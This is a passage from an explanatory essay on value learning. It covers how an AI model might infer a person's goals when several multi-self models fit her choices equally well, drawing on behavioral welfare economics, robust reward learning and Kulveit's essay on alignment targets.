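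Testing the method on simulated agents that follow the rule it assumes shows only that it works when the modeler has guessed the rule correctly. The researchers should also simulate agents that follow other rules and report which goals the method estimates for them. If it estimates the wrong goals with high confidence, good predictions on real data are weak evidence that the estimated goals are right.

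Researchers working with real data should refit the model under a rival rule that is about as flexible. Ke and colleagues' comparison on the labyrinth is useful, but all its multi-goal models switch between goals, so it can't show whether the mice blend them instead. Ashwood and colleagues' method allows blending, with weights that change smoothly. According to Sheng and colleagues, it found the same three goals in the labyrinth as the switching models did. This is decent evidence that water, home and exploration matter to the mice under either rule, although the methods may still assign different values on the goal maps.

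The researchers should then list which ascribed values changed between the models that fit about equally well and which stayed the same. For the walker's 100 hours, walking is ahead of the phone for her as a whole by about 1.5 times the noise in every softmax model. But the planner prefers studying to the phone in one of those models and has the opposite preference in another.

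## Deciding what to report or whom to serve when several models fit

Suppose the walker lets an AI assistant manage her evenings. Three of the earlier models fit the assistant's record of her choices. Model A adds up the two selves' rewards. In Model B, the self with more at stake decides, and in Model C, the planner decides everything. Tonight it is too wet to walk. She will pick up her phone if the assistant leaves it within reach, and she will study if the assistant locks it away.

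An assistant that tries to help the planner should lock the phone away under Models A and B, where the planner likes studying best, but not under Model C, where the planner likes studying least. If the assistant instead gives the person whatever she would choose, the three models agree only while her options stay the same, because all three then predict the phone. If she could also take a nap, which every self likes less than the other options, the planner in Model B would outbid the comfort-seeker by 9 to 7.5, and the person would study. In the other two models, she would still choose the phone.

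| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the planner prefers | Study | Study | Phone |
| Her choice between study and phone | Phone | Phone | Phone |
| Her choice from study, phone and nap | Phone | Study | Phone |

An outcome may also affect the walker differently when somebody else chooses it for her, even from a familiar menu. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describes a person who splits a prize equally with a partner to avoid feeling guilty. He might be happier if somebody else gave him the whole prize, because then he wouldn't be responsible. His choices can't reveal this, because if we ask him to choose between splitting the prize and having somebody else impose the unequal division, he is responsible for that choice too. The walker may likewise pick up her phone because she would feel guilty about ignoring her friends, and be relieved if the assistant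 took it away.

Even an assistant that knew Model A was true would have to decide which self to serve, since the planner would gain 6 and the comfort-seeker would lose 7 if it locked the phone away. Bernheim notes that some economists count a change as an improvement only if no self loses by it, while others use one self's goals as the standard. He considers choosing one self over another an arbitrary judgment by an outsider.

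### Reporting everything that fits

An assistant that can't choose between the models that fit can still report what they have in common. Green and Hojman used this idea in 2007 to compute bounds on welfare.

Bernheim explains what Green and Hojman's method implies when there are only two options. Every rule they consider then amounts to a majority vote, so if a person always chooses x over y, more than half of the weight must be on rankings that put x first. This doesn't show that she is better off with x, because the parts of her that prefer y may matter more to her well-being than to her decisions, and rankings don't show how strongly any part feels. Green and Hojman would conclude only that x may be better for every part of her and that y can't be better for all of them.

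For the walker on a wet evening, the subagents that favor the phone over studying could hold anywhere from just over half of the weight to all of it. So the assistant can say that locking the phone away would go against some part of her, but it can't say whether any part would welcome it.

The bounds can be narrower for someone whose choices conflict. The scroller chooses the walk over the phone when those are the only options, but picks the phone when she could also study. If her selves decide by plurality, selves with more than half of the weight must prefer the walk to the phone. But the phone has the most first places of the three options, so selves with more than a third of the weight rank it first and therefore prefer it to the walk. The share that prefers the walk is therefore between a half and two-thirds. An assistant that swapped her phone for a walk would please selves with most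 of the weight and displease selves with at least a third. For the walker, who also prefers the walk to the phone but never contradicts herself, the same share could be anything from half to all.

These numbers depend on the rule. If second place on the full menu is worth 0.8 points instead of none, a ranking of walk, phone, study gives the walk only 0.2 points more than the phone, while a ranking of phone, study, walk gives the phone a whole point more than the walk. The phone can then win even if almost five-sixths of the weight is on rankings that put the walk first.

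Limiting the number of selves can tighten the bounds further. In their later paper, Green and Hojman point out that de Clippel and Eliaz get more precise welfare calculations by allowing only two selves. In that bargaining model, the walker's choices imply that both selves prefer the phone to studying, so locking the phone away would be bad for both. This welfare judgment is as precise as one can be, but it's wrong about the planner if Model A is true.

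Bernheim's main objection to the method is that its bounds depend on which decision processes the researcher is willing to consider. He writes the set of preferences that fit as $\Pi(\Gamma, C)$, where $\Gamma$ is the set of those processes and $C$ is the record of choices. Green and Hojman say only that people choose *as if* they used one of the processes in their $\Gamma$, and give no evidence that people actually do. But a model outside $\Gamma$ can describe the same choices equally well, and then it is hard to see why its preferences should be left out of the bounds.

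One can reply by enlarging $\Gamma$ and reporting whatever still holds. If the rule never picks an option when every self prefers another one on the menu, then some part of the walker prefers the phone to studying. Models A, B and C meet this condition, as do the rules that Green and Hojman consider. The conclusion doesn't identify which part prefers the phone, but the assistant can rely on it without knowing how the walker decides.

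Economists can do better with groups of people than with the selves inside one person. In *Empirical welfare economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2025) start from each person's past choices instead of assuming that they know everyone's utility. They test whether an allocation could be efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing, under at least one set of utilities that fits those choices. They also bound how inefficient an allocation is. This works because each person leaves a separate record of choices, whereas the planner and the comfort-seeker share one.

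### Ranking the options without any selves

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose judging what is better for a person without modeling the selves. They count x as better than y, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if the person never chooses y when x is available. An assistant can work this out from the person's choices without knowing what produced them.

For the walker, this gives a complete ranking. She never chooses the phone or studying when she could walk, and never chooses studying when she could use her phone, so the walk is better than the phone and the phone is better than studying. On a wet evening, when she can't walk, the assistant should not interfere with her phone use.

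The relation can't contain a cycle, for the same reason that choices satisfying IIA can't. If she chose from a menu containing the whole cycle, a better option would have been available whichever one she chose. But this argument requires her choice from that larger menu. If the assistant had seen only pairs, a person who chose x over y, y over z and z over x would seem to have no best option.

Bernheim and Rangel also prove that $P^*$ is the most discerning relation that never overrules a choice, meaning that it never ranks something else on the menu above what she chose. If another relation ranked y above x and $P^*$ didn't, she must have chosen x at least once when y was available, and the other relation would overrule that choice.

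They criticize Green and Hojman's approach for departing from standard welfare economics even when a person's choices are perfectly consistent. For the walker, standard economics and $P^*$ both rank the phone above studying, while Green and Hojman would say only that the phone might be better for every part of her. As Bernheim describes their view, Green and Hojman would answer that standard economics claims too much, because it ignores minority preferences that never get their way. If the walker does have a part that wants to study and always loses, $P^*$ gives that part no weight. The criticism should therefore persuade only someone who already accepts her choices as the standard.

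When choices conflict, $P^*$ often doesn't rank the options. It doesn't rank the walk and the phone for the scroller, because she has chosen each when the other was available. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a shopper who takes strawberry jam when the only alternatives are one other flavor and no jam, but takes nothing when there are thirty flavors. One could judge that strawberry jam is best for him because he chooses it when the decision is simple, or that leaving without jam is best because he does that when he sees the large display. Bernheim and Rangel think his choices support both judgments.

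The walker's choices also conflict once we include the library, where she studies whenever she can. The only ranking $P^*$ now gives among her three options is the walk above the phone. Bernheim and Rangel show that when she chooses consistently within each place and faces every menu in both, $P^*$ is equivalent to treating her as a home self and a library self and requiring both to agree. These selves aren't the planner and the comfort-seeker, who in Model A both influence her choices in each place, with weights that differ between the two places.

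The assistant might avoid this conflict by treating studying in the library and studying at home as different options. Bernheim and Rangel suggest counting a feature as part of an option if it affects only the experience, like the color of a car, but not if it concerns who is choosing or when. Quiet surroundings are part of the experience, so separating the two options would be reasonable here. It would be less reasonable if the library merely reminded her of the exam when she was choosing. Bernheim and Rangel accept that people will draw this line differently.

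Even if the assistant leaves out the selves, it may still need a model. If it has never seen her choose with a nap on the menu, it has to predict what she would do. Under Model B, adding a nap to the full menu would make her study, so $P^*$ would no longer rank the walk or the phone above studying. Under Model A, the original ranking would hold. But with Bernheim and Rangel's approach, the assistant needs the model only to predict her choices, and it can check a prediction by offering her the menu, which is easier than checking a claim about what her planner wants.

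### Saying what counts as a goal

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions to the evidence from behavior. With several selves, it helps to separate these from assumptions that evidence could test. An experiment that weakened only the comfort-seeker could help show whether the walker adds up rewards or lets the higher bidder win. Even if the experiment worked perfectly, it would leave open the normative question of whether her liking for the phone is a goal to respect or an urge to resist.

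Some assumptions are partly of each kind. Renaming Model C's two selves "first" and "second" would remove the earlier objection that its planner doesn't deserve the name, without changing the behavior the model predicts.

Bernheim gives an example in which the assumption makes all the difference. Suppose studying tonight would cost the walker 3 in comfort and bring her 4 two days later. Whenever she decides, she counts what happens that day in full and everything later at half. Yesterday, she intended to study tonight, because the benefit was worth 2 to her and the cost 1.5. Tonight, the benefit is still worth 2, but the cost is 3, so she doesn't study. Here are three of the ways to describe her:

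- She has one self that cares equally about every day, and she gives today too much weight by mistake. Studying is really worth 4 − 3 = 1 to her, so she ought to do it.
- She has one self whose concern halves with each day that passes, so the benefit is really worth only 1. Her mistake is worrying too much about distant days, and she is right not to study.
- She has a planner that cares equally about every day and a *doer* that cares only about today, and they bargain as equals. The planner would gain 1 if she studied, and the doer would lose 3.

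All three descriptions fit whatever she chooses in problems of this kind, so collecting more choices doesn't help. (Bernheim lists two more, one with a separate self for every decision point and one with a single self that suffers from temptation.) An assistant that assumed the first would lock the phone away, and one that assumed the second would leave it alone. Neither could justify its action by how well its model fits her choices, because the other model fits them equally well. Bernheim doubts that psychology or neuroscience could settle the matter. They may be able to identify her motives, but he doesn't see how they could show which of those motives are preferences.

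In *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioral Datasets*, Rubinstein and Salant (2009) consider a person whose observed preferences vary with circumstances that shouldn't matter to her. They assume that some mental process has distorted one underlying set of preferences, and they work backward to recover it. They do this for small errors of assessment and for satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. To use the method, an economist must identify the right process and also judge that the differences are distortions rather than the wishes of another self.

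It isn't obvious who is entitled to make that judgment. A company that builds the judgment into an assistant makes it for every user, including those who would reject it. The walker has a better claim, since it is her evening. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* proposes asking people which of their preferences they identify with and using the answers to refine welfare rankings. Under this approach, inconsistent behavior isn't automatically a mistake, because a person may endorse the preferences behind it.

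But her answer is also behavior, and the same arbitration rule may produce it. She may say in the library that she identifies with her wish to study, and later say on the sofa that life is short and exams are overrated. If the assistant decides that only the library answer counts, it has made the normative assumption itself. Bernheim and Rangel face the same issue when they allow researchers to exclude some choices from $P^*$, for instance because the person was confused. They want researchers to state such judgments openly and, where possible, justify them by objective criteria. An assistant could at least state its judgment openly by telling the walker that it treats studying as her goal and the phone as a lapse, and letting her change the setting. Her correction would be evidence from one more occasion and wouldn't prove which part of her was right, but she would know how the assistant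 was influencing her evenings and why.

### Limiting the worst case

Perhaps the assistant doesn't need to know which model is true if it can find an action that does acceptably under all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, develop this idea for a single unknown reward. They begin with the set $\mathcal{R}$ of rewards that fit the evidence. For each decision $x$ and reward $r$, a loss $L(r, x)$ measures how badly the decision would turn out if $r$ were the true reward. They then

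$$\text{choose the decision } x \text{ with the smallest } \; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r, x)$$

If the true reward is in the set, the actual loss can't exceed this worst case. Most existing methods pick one reward that fits and treat it as true, which gives no such guarantee.

In Lazzati and Metelli's example, a learner estimates how strongly Alice prefers one way of driving along a road to another. The road contains balls, squares and triangles, which Alice values differently. The rewards that fit the learner's six pieces of evidence, which include demonstrations and comparisons, imply a preference strength anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Their method reports the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while a method that picked an arbitrary fitting reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true value is 0.39, so the midpoint is fairly close. But the range includes both negative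 and positive numbers, so the evidence doesn't determine which way of driving Alice prefers.

A version of the guarantee also holds when the learner has to estimate the data from samples. With high probability, the loss exceeds the worst case by at most a margin chosen in advance, and the data required grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets larger. The algorithm covers only comparisons between two policies and a few kinds of evidence. The worst-case loss may still be too large to accept, and then one needs more evidence or has to settle for a weaker guarantee.

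We can apply the same approach to the wet evening, assuming the assistant serves the planner. The planner prefers studying to the phone by 6 in Models A and B, and the phone to studying by 5 in Model C. The planner could therefore lose 5 if the assistant locks the phone away, and 6 if it doesn't. If rewards build up evenly over time, locking the phone away for half the evening would lose the planner 3 under A and B and 2.5 under C. This last option has the smallest worst-case loss of the three, and many people would probably think of it without any mathematics.

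However, the comparison uses the planner's units, which are arbitrary. In Model C, doubling all of the planner's rewards doesn't change the walker's behavior, because the rule uses only the order of those rewards. But locking the phone away could now mean a loss of 10, which makes it worse than leaving it. Lazzati and Metelli keep every reward between 0 and 1, which prevents unlimited rescaling. Doing the same for the planner would add another assumption about what its numbers mean.

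Worst-case reasoning also depends on which models the assistant includes. Under an equal-weight sum, the planner can have any reward if the comfort-seeker's changes to compensate. Suppose the assistant includes every such pair and limits the planner's rewards to between 0 and 1. The planner could then lose up to 1 if the phone is locked away, up to 1 if it isn't, and up to 0.5 if it is locked away for half the evening. This matches the earlier bound on regret, where a friend could do no better than lose half of the possible maximum. The assistant would compromise on every question about the planner, however much evidence it had about her choices. Worst-case reasoning is useful after other evidence or assumptions have made the set of models small, but it can't replace them.

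An assistant that considers Model C unlikely could instead weigh the models by probability. With the original numbers, locking the phone away has a lower expected loss than leaving it if the probability of Model C is below 6/11. Lazzati and Metelli assume no probabilities over the rewards, so they don't do this. The choices fit all three models equally well, so the probabilities would have to come from what we believe about people in general.

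Bernheim describes a cautious test that needs no units. An option passes if, under every set of preferences that fits, no other option would be better for some selves and worse for none. The phone passes on the wet evening because some self always prefers it to studying. Studying fails because Model C allows both selves to prefer the phone. By this test, the assistant should leave the phone alone, whereas minimizing the planner's worst loss with the original numbers favored locking it away over leaving it. Minimizing the worst loss protects the planner from a large loss, while Bernheim's test protects the walker from a change that every part of her might dislike. Bernheim warns that in many settings no option may pass his test.

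If the assistant has to report a reward instead of choosing an action, a cautious estimate can mislead. Lazzati and Metelli show that the reward with the smallest worst-case error may not be one of those that fit the evidence. For the planner, the midpoint between preferring studying by 6 and preferring the phone by 5 is preferring studying by 0.5. That estimate is off by at most 5.5, but none of the models under consideration has a planner with that preference. The assistant might use the number as a hedge, but it shouldn't tell the walker that her planner is nearly indifferent.

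### Choosing a target in a mind with parts

So far the assistant has been looking for a better answer to what the walker wants. Kulveit's essay *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* asks what an AI should be aligned with if a person is made of parts in the first place. In his tentative picture, the brain is a hierarchy of models that constantly predict what will happen. Some parts of it track a variable such as hunger or social status, predict a desirable value for it, and push for action when the prediction fails. What the person does comes out of the interaction between these parts. He describes four targets:

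- *What the person's mind produces, without asking her.* The AI uses signals such as her approval. Only the result of the internal contest gets a say, so the assistant would leave the phone where it is.
- *What her mind produces when the AI asks.* The AI can then give different parts a voice by choosing its questions. It could get the walker to endorse studying by asking in the library, which gives it a good deal of power to manipulate her.
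- *The whole system, including the way it settles conflicts.* A neural network trained on large amounts of human data might predict what she would want or approve. If this copy then became more capable, some parts might grow faster than others, or the same parts might settle their conflicts differently.
- *What she wants the AI to do.* The AI has to work out what this means. It might end up serving one part of her in a way that part endorses, but Kulveit doesn't know whether there is only one part for which this would work.

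The arbitration rule matters a great deal for a copy of the whole system. Suppose the copy's comfort-seeker became three times as strong. Under Model A, the totals would be 6 for studying, 20 for walking and 21 for the phone, so the copy would use the phone even when it could walk. Under Model B, it would still make all four of the walker's original choices. A developer who had tested the copy only before this change couldn't tell which would happen.

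Kulveit also worries that many proposals deal only with the conscious part of the mind that explains and justifies what we do. If that part mostly keeps track of social rules, an AI that learned from it would learn society's norms more than the person's own values. When the walker tells her assistant that she ought to study, she may only be repeating what people usually say about exams.

A commenter on the essay was more optimistic. If a mind is a collection of agents, each with its own utility function, then aligning an AI with it shouldn't be too hard, provided we find a reasonable way to divide utility fairly among them. This is attractive because the AI wouldn't have to favor one agent, but it would need to know what each agent wants before it could divide utility among them.

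Suppose a fair division gives each self the same share of the distance between its worst and best outcomes, and makes that share as large as possible. Selves that disagree about two activities then spend half the evening on each, while selves that agree spend the whole evening on the one they prefer. Suppose also that the comfort-seeker in Model C has the same goals as the planner. The assistant would then divide two evenings as follows.

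| Options for the evening | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk or phone | Half of each | All walking | All walking |
| Study or phone | Half of each | Half of each | All phone |

No two models give the same answers for both evenings, even though they fit the same record. Under Model A, the assistant would interrupt a walk that she has always chosen over the phone, to be fair to a comfort-seeker that may not want the interruption. Fairness is about how to treat known interests, so the assistant can't use it to determine what those interests are. Inferring them from the walker's choices requires knowing the arbitration rule.

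Kulveit's reply to the commenter was mostly about his model of the mind, which he thought differed from the commenter's. In his model, the parts sit deep in the hierarchy and care only about abstract variables, not directly about people or objects, which makes fair division harder still. The comfort-seeker might have no opinion about phones. To give it a fair share, the assistant would have to know which variable it tracks and how the rest of the mind connects that variable to an evening on the sofa. Kulveit gave the whole hypothesis, with its competing parts, a probability of about 0.8.

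Others doubt that there are parts to be fair to. They see the mind as one process with inconsistent preferences, and a self as a group of those preferences that we have brought into focus for a while. Talking to one's "planner" may help even if no planner exists the rest of the time. Bernheim mentions a more radical possibility, that some behavior comes from a procedure with no coherent goals behind it. The walker might follow a checklist in which she goes outdoors if she can and otherwise picks whatever has a screen. This would produce all four of her choices, and there may then be no true preferences for the assistant to find.

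If the mind is one process, an assistant doesn't have to choose which part to serve. It still has to decide whether to lock away a user's phone when she both wants to study and wants not to, and how much each wish should count. It can infer from her choices which wish prevails, just as it could if the wishes belonged to separate selves. Some decisions avoid this problem because she has no conflicting wishes about them. For example, Kulveit expects the parts of a mind to agree easily that it is better not to die a horrible death, and an assistant can act on that without knowing how many parts there are.
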